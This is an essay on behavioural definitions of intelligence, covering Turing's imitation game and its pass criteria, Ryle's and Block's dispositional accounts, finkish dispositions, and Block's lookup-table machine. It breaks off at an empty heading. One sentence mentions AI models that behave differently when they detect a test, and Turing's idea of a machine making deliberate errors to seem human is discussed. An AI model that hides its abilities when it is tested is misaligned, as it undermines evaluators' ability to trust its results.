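# Behavioural Definitions of Intelligence and the Reliability of Imitation Tests

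## What is a behavioural definition of intelligence, and what did Turing propose?

Under a behavioural definition of intelligence, being intelligent means behaving in certain ways, or tending to when the occasion arises. Internal workings are not part of the definition, so a brain, a computer and a creature with an unfamiliar biology would all qualify on the same terms. An imitation test applies this idea by having a judge exchange messages with hidden participants. A machine passes if the judge cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. The best-known example is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Philosophers have argued over it ever since, and language models (programs that learn from huge quantities of text how to continue it) have now passed some versions.

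In this debate, "intelligent" means something like having thought or reason, the sense the philosopher Ned Block gives it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In everyday talk the word often ranks people, as when a teacher calls one pupil more intelligent than another. In Block's sense, every pupil in the class is intelligent and a thermostat is not. Turing mostly wrote of thinking rather than intelligence.

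### Why behaviour?

People cannot observe each other's thoughts, so they infer that others think from what they say and do. Turing (1950) used this point in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to answer the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had argued in a 1949 lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that if Jefferson meant that one can be sure a machine thinks only by being that machine, then by the same reasoning one can be sure a man thinks only by being that man. That is solipsism, the view that one's own mind is the only one whose existence one can know. Hardly anyone lives by this view, and people instead adopt what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He saw no reason to hold machines to a stricter rule.

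Other people have the same kind of brain as we do and grew up in much the same way, which gives us some reason to accept the polite convention that they think, a reason we lack for a talking machine. Still, Turing's reply means that the critic has to say what is necessary beyond behaviour, and why.

A behavioural standard also ignores traits that seem irrelevant to thought. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recalls Turing's 1952 radio remark that the brain has the consistency of cold porridge, and that nobody should care.

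### The game of 1950

Turing began his paper with the question "Can machines think?" and dropped it within a paragraph. Answering it required definitions of "machine" and "think". He thought it absurd to take these from ordinary usage, since an opinion poll could then settle the question. He also had reason to avoid ordinary usage because, at the time, it implied that machines could not think. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) points out that the Oxford English Dictionary of the day contrasted a machine with a being that has life, consciousness and will. Someone who had attended the 1949 Manchester seminars on mind and machine, where Turing met much of his opposition, quoted that entry against him.

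His substitute starts as a parlour game played by three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of a judge (Turing's "interrogator"), who knows them only as X and Y. The judge can question either of them and receives typewritten answers, ideally over a teleprinter, so that their voices can't be heard. At the end, the judge must say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the judge choose wrongly. He might answer a question about his hair by saying that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the judge, and probably does best by telling the truth, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help because the man can type the same words.

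A machine then takes the man's place. Turing replaced the original question with whether the judge would now be wrong as often as when a man played the part.

Turing was not consistent about who the other player is. Gonçalves counts four pairings in the paper: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, machine and man. Some commentators conclude that the machine must impersonate a woman. Jack Copeland, in an introduction to Turing's paper, thinks this unlikely, because Turing later gives the second part to a man and in 1952 describes the machine as pretending to be a man. Copeland reads the man-woman game as a baseline for scoring. Present-day versions generally set a machine against a person of either sex, and both are called "witnesses", a word Turing also used.

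The text-only channel hides the machinery and draws what Turing called "a fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities, so that a machine is not penalised for lacking human skin. Within that limit, the judge can ask about almost anything. Turing's specimen questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines, saying it could never write poetry), a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness takes about thirty seconds over the sum and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing does not comment on the error there, but later in the paper he says that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes deliberately, since its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine.

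### The forecast is not the test

Turing also made a prediction that has become more famous than the rules. He believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits (some 125 megabytes) to play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the forecast allows for judges who do better than chance but are wrong in at least three games out of ten.

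Turing's text gives little support for treating 30% as the pass mark, as many people have since done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* stresses that the percentage and the five minutes belong to a prediction about the state of computing around 2000, and that anyone running the test may set them differently. Whether the prediction was accurate is a separate question from whether the test is a good one. Gonçalves goes further and links the figure to Turing's next prediction, that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. On this view, the 30% was a rough picture of a change in culture, not a threshold.

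Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, finds three pass criteria in the literature, that is, rules for turning judges' verdicts into a pass or a fail. Some writers use the figures in Turing's forecast, some require the machine to beat chance at convincing the judge that it is the human, and some compare the machine with the man in the man-woman game. The choice of criterion can decide the result. Suppose that men fool the judge in 40% of games and a machine does so in 35%. The machine passes by the forecast's figure but fails by the other two criteria. The comparison with the man is most likely Turing's own criterion, since he proposed it as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?". But he never said how many games or judges a fair trial would need.

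In 1952 Turing gave a much more cautious estimate, saying that it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. This need not contradict his earlier forecast, because five minutes with an average judge is a far easier test than unlimited questioning.

### Two witnesses or one

In the three-party form, which Turing described in a 1950 paper, a judge questions two witnesses, knowing that exactly one is a machine. The natural score is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human, which would be 50% by chance. In the two-party form, the judge questions a single witness and says whether it is a human or a machine. Turing mentions this form in the same paper and compares it to a viva voce, an oral examination that tests whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

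He had begun with one opponent at a time. In a 1948 report, which Proudfoot quotes in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, a weak chess player plays from a separate room against either another weak player or a "paper machine", a set of written rules that a human operator works through by hand. Turing said the player may find it quite difficult to tell which, and he claimed to have done a less tidy version of the experiment himself. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) points out an ambiguity in this set-up. People show few recognisably human traits while playing chess, so if the judge cannot tell the players apart, the reason may be that the machine resembles a human or that the task makes the human resemble a machine. Open conversation leaves more room for differences to show, though Turing seems to have adopted it mainly to satisfy his critics. According to Gonçalves (2025), in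 *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, he was content with chess until Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued for the importance of language in 1949.

Turing returned to the two-party form, this time with a jury, in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a BBC radio discussion that also included Jefferson and the mathematician Max Newman. Jurors, who should not be experts on machines, each question one hidden witness at a time. They do this "quite a number of times", and sometimes the witness really is a man. The machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of them. Turing noticed that a juror afraid of looking foolish could say "machine" every time without proper consideration. Such a juror would fail every human as well as every machine, so a two-party result means little unless we know how often the same jurors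 accept real people. The three-party form prevents this because the judge has to call one of the two witnesses human.

Turing told his radio audience that the machine could use all sorts of tricks to seem more human. But Gonçalves argues that the test excludes machines built specially to pass it. He cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing called it a gross form of cheating to direct a machine's education so that it grew into a form its makers had fixed in advance. The two remarks are consistent if the tricks are what the machine does during the test and the cheating concerns how it acquired its ability. Even so, it is hard to say how much coaching Turing would have allowed.

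### What a pass might mean

Someone who reports that a machine passed an imitation test may treat this as meeting a definition of intelligence, as evidence of intelligence, or only as a measure of how humanlike the machine is.

If passing the imitation game defines intelligence, the definition is operational, meaning that it equates a property with the result of a specified test. Defining temperature as whatever a thermometer reads is another example. Block objects that such a definition makes the test infallible. It becomes absurd to ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for an extraneous reason such as a broken cable. Turing said on the radio that he did not want to give such a definition, though many writers have credited him with one. Whether he was a behaviourist in some looser sense is still in dispute. Copeland also points out that,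 in the 1950 paper, Turing allowed for a machine that does something deserving to be called thinking but loses the game because its thinking is so unlike a human's. Passing is therefore not necessary for thinking. It could still be sufficient, just as breathing unaided is sufficient for being alive although some living patients cannot do it.

In 1976, the philosopher James Moor proposed that passing the test is evidence of intelligence. If a machine passed a rigorous test, people would have good grounds for inferring that it was intelligent, though poor performance in later tests could overturn that inference. This claim is less ambitious than a definition and easier to defend, but its supporters must say how strong the evidence is.

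Of the three, the judges' verdicts directly measure only human-likeness, which is enough for some purposes. One use of Turing-style tests that Proudfoot mentions is creating believable characters for video games, and a studio can do this without settling whether the characters think. Concluding that a machine thinks because judges took it for a person requires a further argument, and running more imitation games would not provide one.

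### Reliability, validity and safety claims

A test is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it with other judges, on other occasions or in other settings. For example, two examiners are marking reliably if they give the same essay the same grade. A test is valid to the degree that it measures the property people use it to establish. A spelling test may rank a class in the same order every week and still be a poor way of finding out who can write a good story. Turing took Jefferson's argument as a denial of the "validity" of the imitation game. Unreliability would be a separate problem, because an unchanged machine could then pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday.

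A safety claim states that a system will not cause a given harm, in a given use, above a given rate. For example, the claim might be that a chatbot on a pharmacy's help line will recommend a dangerous dose in fewer than one conversation in 100,000. Turing's game did not address such claims, but it becomes relevant to them when people treat a system's success with judges as a reason to trust it with customers or patients.

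Can intelligence consist of behaviour, or of tendencies to behave, if a machine might give every right answer without thinking? Should the definition depend at all on a judge's opinion? If passing the test is only evidence of intelligence, how strong is that evidence, and how much does it vary with the judges and the test's design? There may be ways to measure behaviour without asking who seems human. If a machine can seem human and still act badly, it is unclear how passing the test could support a claim that the machine is safe.

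## Can intelligence consist in dispositions to behave?

A behavioural definition cannot equate intelligence with what someone is doing at the moment, because a chess champion is still intelligent while asleep. As Block points out in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, a thing may be intelligent without ever having had the chance to show it. Behaviourists, who try to define the mental in terms of behaviour, therefore appeal to dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way if certain conditions arise. A wine glass is fragile in this sense even if nobody ever drops it.

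### Ryle's account of the mind

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the best-known dispositional account of the mind in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He attacked what he called "the dogma of the ghost in the machine", the belief that a person's visible actions are the effects of a second, hidden series of mental acts. Someone who believes this takes "that was a clever move" as a guess about a hidden event in the player's mind. Ryle took it as a remark about the move itself, in light of what the player is able and inclined to do.

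One of his arguments is a regress. Suppose an act is intelligent only if the agent first thinks of a suitable rule and then applies it. Thinking of a rule can itself be done well or badly, since a man about to dive in after a drowning swimmer might call to mind a recipe. So that thinking must be intelligent too, which requires earlier intelligent thinking, and so on without end, and nobody could ever begin to act. The regress counts against the idea that intelligence always comes from prior deliberation. It does not rule out that something inside the agent causes the intelligent act, because a process in the brain is not an act that the agent performs cleverly or stupidly.

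Two performances can look exactly alike and differ in intelligence. A parrot may squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone states premises that prove it. One boy may reel off the answer to a multiplication while thinking about cricket, and another may give the same answer after working it out. Ryle agreed that we have to look beyond the performance to tell such cases apart, but he thought we do this by looking at other performances. If a soldier hits the bull's-eye, we find out whether it was luck by watching whether he still shoots close when the wind rises and the target moves, whether his misses get closer to the centre, and what advice he gives the man beside him. A modest amount of varied evidence like this is usually enough to settle the question, though no single shot is.

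Getting things right is not enough for Ryle either. A good clock keeps time and a circus seal performs its tricks without a slip, but he would call neither intelligent. An intelligent agent applies standards to its own work by noticing lapses, correcting them and building on what succeeded. Each performance changes the next, whereas in a mere habit each one copies the last. A behaviourist can accept all this, because learning from mistakes also shows up in behaviour over a long enough period.

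Mental dispositions show themselves in endlessly different ways. Ryle's example is the pride of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*. Jane Austen had to convey it through what the heroine did, said and felt in many different situations, because a person with that kind of pride doesn't always do any one thing. Intelligence is at least as varied, so a short list of set responses could not define it.

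Ryle also denied that a disposition is a cause. When a stone hits a glass and breaks it, the impact is the cause, and saying that the glass was brittle adds only that it was the sort of thing that breaks when stones hit it. Later in *The Concept of Mind*, he compares statements about dispositions to season tickets, because they allow us to make a certain kind of inference repeatedly. Anyone who knows that John Doe knows French can infer from "Doe read a telegram in French" that he understood it. The statement that Doe knows French allows this inference even if nothing involving French is going on in his mind when the statement is made.

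### A disposition as a list

Block offers a more formal version. To a first approximation, he says, one can specify a disposition with a list of conditionals, perhaps an infinite one, that link inputs to outputs:

- If i<sub>1</sub> happens, the system produces o<sub>1</sub>.
- If i<sub>2</sub> happens, the system produces o<sub>2</sub>.
- And so on.

A list of how a glass would respond to different inputs needs little more than a line or two. For a system that holds conversations, each input on the list is everything the two parties have said so far, and each output is the system's next reply. Because the list describes what the system would say, it also covers remarks that nobody will ever make.

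A strict behaviourist also has to describe the inputs and outputs without using mental words, or the definition will be circular. This is difficult, as Block's example of throwing shows. The same arm movements could be a throw if they had one mental cause and a dance to get rid of ants if they had another. Saying that a man threw a ball is therefore partly a description of his mind.

Scholars disagree about whether Ryle wanted to reduce the mind to a list of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) includes him among the philosophers who explicitly endorsed the simplest conditional analysis. The same encyclopedia's *Gilbert Ryle* calls this a misreading and says he never tried to translate statements about minds into conditionals about behaviour. His text partly supports both views. He says that to be brittle just is to be likely to shatter in certain circumstances.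 But when he writes out a conditional for "knows French", he immediately calls it too precise, because we would not withdraw the statement that a man knows French if he failed to respond when drunk, asleep or in a panic. He also accepted that people calculate silently and hear tunes in their heads. It seems fair to credit Ryle with the idea that mental terms describe dispositions, and Block with the list.

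### Repairing the definition

Block rejects the view that intelligence is a disposition to behave, but he first improves the behaviourist's definition step by step so that he can argue against the best version of it. He starts with the operational definition, which makes the Turing test infallible.

His first repair is to say that an intelligent system is *disposed* to pass the test. A result is then evidence of the disposition, so it makes sense again to ask whether a particular result was misleading. A person who has the disposition may fail because of a faulty keyboard, and a program may pass by a fluke without having it.

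This version still relies on a judge, who may identify an intelligent machine as a machine by its odd style, or be fooled by a mindless one. Block therefore removes the judge and defines intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, as the disposition to produce a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. A system that answers ten questions well but would have talked nonsense in reply to an eleventh lacks this disposition, even if it satisfies its questioner.

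Block's repair requires someone to say what "sensible" means without using mental terms, and he very much doubts that anyone can. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* he treats this as a reason to reject such a definition of intelligence outright, because a sensible reply is itself a mental notion. In the 1981 paper he lets the behaviourist use the word and asks whether the definition would be right even then.

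### What the standard objections show

Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised probably the most influential objection to behaviourism: how a desire makes someone behave depends on the person's other beliefs and desires. Suppose that wanting an ice cream consists in being disposed to take one when somebody holds it out. A man who wants an ice cream will take it only if he believes that it is ice cream and not, say, axle grease. He must also have no stronger conflicting desire, such as a wish to avoid owing a favour to the person offering it. A definition of the desire will have to mention these other beliefs and desires, and a definition of each of them will have the same problem. One response is to define all the mental states together, by how they interact with one another and with behaviour. Functionalists do roughly this, but since their definitions refer to inner states, they have given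 up on defining the mind by behaviour alone.

Hilary Putnam objected by imagining perfect actors, a community of "super-super-spartans" who feel pain but have no tendency to wince, groan or complain. If such people are possible, no disposition to behave is necessary for pain. Perfect pretenders, who groan convincingly but feel nothing, would likewise show that no such disposition is sufficient for it. Real cases of paralysis also support the first point, since a completely paralysed patient can be in pain and show no sign of it.

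Most philosophers accept that these objections defeat behavioural definitions of pain, belief and desire. Block agrees, and adds that they also defeat one plausible behaviourist view of intelligence, on which being intelligent consists in having beliefs and desires that change in suitable ways. That view works only if belief and desire have good behavioural definitions. But the definition of intelligence in terms of sensible replies does not depend on belief and desire, so it needs separate treatment.

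A disposition to behave intelligently is not necessary for intelligence. A paralysed mathematician is intelligent but has no disposition to reply to anything. An intelligent person might pretend to be stupid for life, and an intelligent machine might keep quiet because it believed that acting intelligently was against its interests.

The other half is the claim that the disposition is sufficient, so that anything disposed to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says is intelligent. To refute this with a perfect actor, we would need someone unintelligent who pretends perfectly to be intelligent. Block finds it hard to see how such a person could exist. Someone who feels no pain but wants to seem to be in pain can do so by groaning at the right moments, but someone with no intelligence who wants to seem intelligent has to work out how an intelligent person would answer an unexpected question on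 any subject, which takes intelligence.

Ryle's distinction between hypocrites, who pretend to have motives, and charlatans, who pretend to have skills, helps to explain the asymmetry. A hypocrite can keep up the act indefinitely without acquiring the motives. But if a quack doctor kept curing patients, whatever was wrong with them, and luck could not explain it, we would have to admit that he could cure people. Intelligence is more like a skill than a motive in this respect.

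Behaviourists can accept this result, because many of them cared mainly about sufficient conditions. It is also consistent with Turing's view, since he allowed that a thinking machine might lose the game. But the argument is weaker than it may appear, because it gives us reason to think only that no *mind* without intelligence could keep up the pretence. It does not cover things with no mind at all, such as Block's own counterexample, the lookup-table machine, which answers every remark by finding a reply stored in advance.

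### From disposition to capacity

Block's last repair is meant to save the necessary condition as well. He replaces "disposition" with "capacity", an ability that a thing may have without being inclined or free to use it. Intelligence becomes the capacity to produce sensible replies to whatever anyone says. In the list of conditionals, an internal state s now joins each input:

- If the system is in state s<sub>a</sub> and i<sub>a</sub> happens, it produces o<sub>a</sub>.
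- If the system is in state s<sub>b</sub> and i<sub>b</sub> happens, it produces o<sub>b</sub>.
- And so on.

In a person, these states would include suitable beliefs and desires, and working organs of speech or movement. In a machine, they might include only intact fuses. The paralysed mathematician has the capacity because she would answer if her muscles worked, and the lifelong fool has it because he would answer sensibly if he wanted to. The Chisholm–Geach objection also loses its force, since a conflicting desire can stop people from using a capacity they still have.

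Ryle had already distinguished capacities from tendencies. He observed that "tends to" implies "can" but is not implied by it. He classed believing as a tendency and knowing as a capacity, because a person who knows something is able to get it right. Intelligence, like knowing, seems to be a capacity.

Block admits that his account is sketchy about which internal states may go into the conditionals. Ryle's examples of the word "can" show why this matters. John Doe can swim because he has learnt to and has not forgotten, whereas Richard Roe can swim only in the sense that he could learn if he were willing. If s may be any internal state, a computer with nothing installed has the capacity for sensible conversation, because it would converse sensibly in the state produced by loading the right program. The behaviourist needs a rule that admits motives and working muscles but excludes the acquisition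 of new abilities, and it is not obvious that anyone could state one in behavioural terms.

There is a further problem when the obstacle is a permanent part of the system. A person who often makes mistakes in arithmetic can still be following the rule for addition, and one suggested explanation is that the person is disposed to give correct sums but other dispositions sometimes interfere. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, reply that at least some of the interfering dispositions are always fairly permanent features of the same person. It is then arbitrary to treat the correct answers as what the person is really disposed to give and the errors as interference. Much the same reply applies to someone who credits a machine with a capacity for sensible conversation that its own make-up always blocks.

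Capacities are also harder to test than dispositions, because a system that never uses a capacity behaves just like one that lacks it. This is a practical problem with AI models that behave differently when they detect a test.

### When the conditionals fail

The argument so far has assumed, as most philosophers did for a long time, that conditionals can capture a disposition. On the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if s happened. In 1994 C. B. Martin published a counterexample that had been circulating among philosophers for years.

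A wire is "live" if it is disposed to conduct a current when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined connecting a live wire to a device, the electro-fink, that detects any such contact and immediately cuts the wire off from the generator. The wire is live as long as nothing touches it, but if a conductor touched it, no current would flow, because the touch would remove the disposition it was supposed to trigger. Philosophers call such a disposition "finkish". The device can also work the other way round, switching on a dead wire whenever a conductor touches it. It is then true that a current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the wire is dead.

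David Lewis (1997) argues in *Finkish Dispositions* that a disposition can vanish before it takes effect, even if causes do not work instantaneously, because many dispositions take time to act. If the effect is enough current to electrocute someone, an ordinary fast circuit-breaker can be the fink, the thing that removes the disposition in time.

Lewis concluded that the simple analysis was false but repairable. He assumed that a disposition has a causal basis, meaning some property B of the thing that joins with the stimulus to bring about the response. In glass, B might be a certain microscopic structure. His reformed analysis is, in outline:

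- x is disposed to give r in response to s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B such that, were s to happen while B stayed in place for long enough, s and B would together cause r.

(The full version adds that B must be everything x itself contributes to the cause, which rules out a thing that has only part of what is needed and gains the rest at the last moment.) The live wire now counts as live, because it would carry a current if something touched it *and* it stayed connected.

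"Intrinsic" means that the property belongs to the thing itself, not to its surroundings. Lewis gives the example of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a big brother who is strong and willing to fight. The disposition to hurt people who bother Willie belongs to the brother. Similarly, a student who takes an oral examination with a hidden earpiece would answer any question well, but only because a friend in the next room would whisper the answer to her. All the simple conditionals about her are true, but the disposition to answer well belongs to the friend.

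Lewis's analysis deals less easily with dispositions that persist while something blocks their effect. In *Antidotes all the way down?*, Bird (2004) describes a person who swallows a fatal poison after taking its antidote. The antidote changes the body but not the poison, so the person lives even though the causal basis of the poison's power to kill remains throughout. Lewis replies that we have described the trigger badly. He says a poison is something disposed to kill people who take it *without its antidote*, and that this is a point about the word "poison", not about dispositions in general.

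Bird finds two faults in this kind of reply. Nobody could list every possible antidote to every poison, and the new disposition explains less than the old one did. Suppose someone takes dimercaprol, which counteracts arsenic but not cobra venom, and then dies from a cobra bite. If the venom's only disposition were to kill people who had taken no antidote to any poison, that disposition could not explain the death, because the victim had taken one.

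Choi and Gundersen defend the simple analysis. They maintain that a glass in thick packing is not disposed to break when knocked, but only to break when knocked without the packing. They therefore have to deny that dispositions are intrinsic, because an identical glass outside its packing is disposed to break when knocked. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* argues that both defences fail. According to *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, the standard view today is that the conditional analysis is false.

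### A worked example

Bird's example of an irascible man shows how this trouble affects mental dispositions. Suppose the stimulus is someone jostling him in a queue and the response is shouting. On an ordinary day, he would shout if jostled. The simple conditional is true and he is irascible, so the analysis gives the right answer.

Now suppose that he has come to believe that anger is a sin, so he carries a fast-acting drug that makes him placid and takes it the moment he feels a jolt. The simple conditional becomes false, because he would not shout. Yet he was irascible when he joined the queue, which is why he carries the drug. Lewis's analysis gives the right answer. If the jolt came and B, the state of the man's nervous system that underlies his temper, stayed as it was, he would shout.

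Suppose instead that he has no drug and bites his tongue. He keeps B throughout and still does not shout. Lewis's conditional is then false, so the analysis counts the man as placid unless we rewrite the stimulus as "someone jostles him while he is not restraining himself". But he restrains himself because of a belief about sin and a wish to avoid it, so the rewritten conditional has to allow for his other mental states, as Chisholm and Geach would have predicted.

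Conversation works the same way. We can't state how an intelligent person would reply to a remark without adding that she is paying attention, wants to answer, sees no reason to lie, and so on. Block suggests that the behaviourist could describe such states in physiological terms. That avoids mental vocabulary, but the behaviourist would still have to identify the right physiological states, and it is hard to see how, except by finding out which ones accompany wanting to answer.

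Finks and antidotes show that we cannot replace a disposition with a list of what a system would do, but they do not refute the claim that intelligence is a disposition or capacity. Lewis's repair also brings something internal into the definition, because the system must have some property B that helps to cause its replies. A behaviourist can accept this requirement as long as any such property is enough for intelligence. Block holds that some are not, a view he calls psychologism.

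### Later dispositional accounts

Eric Schwitzgebel keeps Ryle's idea but gives up the attempt to state exact conditionals. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), he argues that to believe something is to fit, closely enough, a stereotype made up of many dispositions. A woman who believes there is milk in the fridge will tend to say so if asked, go to the fridge when she wants some, infer that she need not buy any, and feel surprised if the shelf is empty. She need not fit the stereotype perfectly, and we can excuse a lapse if something like tiredness or a wish to deceive explains it.

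This allows for in-between cases. Ryle describes a skater who insists that the ice will hold but keeps to the edge of the pond and calls his children away from the middle. Ryle concludes that the man has qualms. Schwitzgebel's account allows us to say that the skater partly fits the profile of someone who believes the ice is safe, and that there may be no further fact about whether he really believes it.

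Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum argue in *Against Dispositionalism* (2018) that, on such an account, belief cannot explain what psychologists use it to explain. We ordinarily say that the woman went to the fridge because she believed there was milk in it. If her belief is a pattern that includes going to the fridge, this comes close to saying that she went because she is the sort of person who goes. They think a belief is a stored mental representation that causes the pattern. A follower of Ryle could answer that "because it was brittle" is also a kind of explanation, though it tells us little about how glass breaks.

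Schwitzgebel's account is not a behavioural definition, because the dispositional profile for a belief includes feelings of surprise. Two systems could therefore behave identically but differ in what they believe.

Daniel Dennett, who studied under Ryle, stays closer to behaviour. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* he says that everybody laughs at the errors Ryle attacked once someone points them out, but that few people manage to avoid them. His own theory, set out in *True Believers* (1981) and other works, distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from the design of its program. Usually it is far easier to treat the computer as a rational player that knows the rules and wants to win, and to work out what such a player ought to do. Dennett calls this third method the intentional stance.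 He holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail by this method has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them.

This may sound too easy to satisfy, since we could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that it is in the best possible place. Dennett replies that this description gains us nothing, because we already knew that the lectern would not move. Describing people in this way gains us an enormous amount. Martians who could calculate the motion of every particle on Earth, but who never thought of us as having beliefs, would miss what a stockbroker's phone call has in common with a typed order for the same shares. Dennett holds that the pattern they miss is real, even though noticing it requires taking a certain stance.

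The main difficulty is that predictive success depends only on what a system does, not on how it does it. The lookup-table machine would talk about its plans and opinions as consistently as a person, and anyone who treated it as a rational speaker would predict its replies very well. It would therefore have beliefs by Dennett's standard, and people who think it obviously has none take this to refute the standard.

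## Could a machine give every right answer and still not be intelligent?

After Block's repairs, the behaviourist claim is that anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says is intelligent. The lookup-table machine is his counterexample. It has that capacity, but he thinks anyone who learns how it works will agree it has "the intelligence of a toaster". *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quotes a 1956 passage in which Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had already sketched the idea. They observed that a machine with a dictionary of responses to every possible input would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without thinking in the ordinary sense. Block worked the idea out in detail, and philosophers now often call his machine Blockhead.

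### How the machine works

Most of the work happens before the test, which in this example lasts an hour.

1. The programmers list every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour or less. English has a finite number of words and typing takes time, so the list is finite, though enormous.
2. They keep only the strings that read as a conversation in which at least one party always makes sense. The other party can type anything. What makes sense depends on the context: if the first sentence is "Let's see you talk nonsense", a nonsensical answer is sensible.
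3. They record these strings on a tape and give the machine a simple program for searching it.
4. In the test, the judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

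Block suggests that the programmers will need a specific character to write answers for. They might record what his Aunt Bertha would say if her nephew sat her down at a teletype and asked her silly questions.

He also describes a more economical version, in which the programmers write only one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. The conversations then form a tree that branches whenever the judge speaks. Suppose that the judge has three turns and can type only "How are you?" (H) or "What did I just ask?" (W). Half of the tree, covering every conversation that begins with H, might look like this:

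| What the judge has typed so far | Stored reply |
|---|---|
| H | Well, thank you, apart from my knee. |
| H, H | Much the same as before, dear. |
| H, W | You asked how I was. |
| H, H, H | That's three times you've asked me. |
| H, H, W | How I was, for the second time. |
| H, W, H | I told you, it's my knee. |
| H, W, W | You asked me what you had just asked. |

The other half has seven more replies, so the whole tree has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 replies and covers eight complete conversations. Written out as separate strings, those eight conversations would contain 48 remarks. The tree contains only 28, because conversations that start the same way share their opening.

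A programmer foresaw that the judge might ask the two earlier questions and wrote the reply "How I was, for the second time" to suit them. The reply seems to show that the machine remembers those questions, but during the test the machine only finds its place in the tree.

With N possible remarks per turn and T turns, the programmers must write N + N<sup>2</sup> + … + N<sup>T</sup> replies. Each extra turn makes the table about N times bigger. With only two possible remarks, fifty turns would require more than 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> replies.

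The Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) that the machine must also get its timing right. Aunt Bertha, the person it imitates, would take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would notice if the machine took equally long over both. Each stored reply therefore needs a record of when to type each character.

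### What the example is meant to refute

Block argues against the claim that a capacity for sensible replies is *sufficient* for intelligence. If the machine has the capacity but no intelligence, the claim is false, and so are the cruder definitions based on a disposition or a passed test. He concludes in favour of psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation while one was fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all.

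Under psychologism, an intelligent being can work differently from us. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. Psychologism requires only that at least one way of producing the right behaviour does not count as intelligent. In the same way, a teacher can reject a copied answer without insisting that everyone solve the problem by the same method.

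The machine has the capacity to give sensible replies, even though its programmers wrote them. Block contrasts it with a two-way radio, which gives out sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end but has no capacity to produce them, because that person has to hear our questions first. The machine's programmers don't have to hear the questions, and it will still answer if they died before the test began.

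Block thinks the example extends beyond conversation. An intelligent creature could have eyes that work like a film camera and send its brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many sequences of these pictures are possible in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to each. A robot could then do everything a person can do by looking up each response. McDermott finds this much harder to imagine than the typed version. The robot's table would have to allow for a jet passing overhead and for every way an opponent might return a ping-pong ball, and he suspects that the programmers would end up listing the possible positions of all the atoms within a light-hour.

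### How big the table would be

Block gives a rough estimate for the typed version. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues had calculated that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10<sup>15</sup> of them are meaningful. If an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, there are (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup> possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree is smaller because it branches only when the judge types. If 50 of the 100 sentences are the judge's, it has about (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>50</sup> = 10<sup>750</sup> complete conversations, which is still hopelessly large.

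McDermott allows the judge to type up to 500 characters at a time, mainly using the 10,000 most common words, which excludes most gibberish. In his 2013 draft, he still counts about 10<sup>367</sup> possible remarks for a single turn. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10<sup>185</sup> cubic Planck lengths (a Planck length is about 10<sup>-35</sup> metres), so the table for one turn would not fit in it even if each entry took up one cubic Planck length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his published estimate for 50 exchanges as about 10<sup>22278</sup> nodes, or branching points in the tree. That implies more than 10<sup>445</sup> remarks per turn, so he must have raised the count after the draft.

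### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

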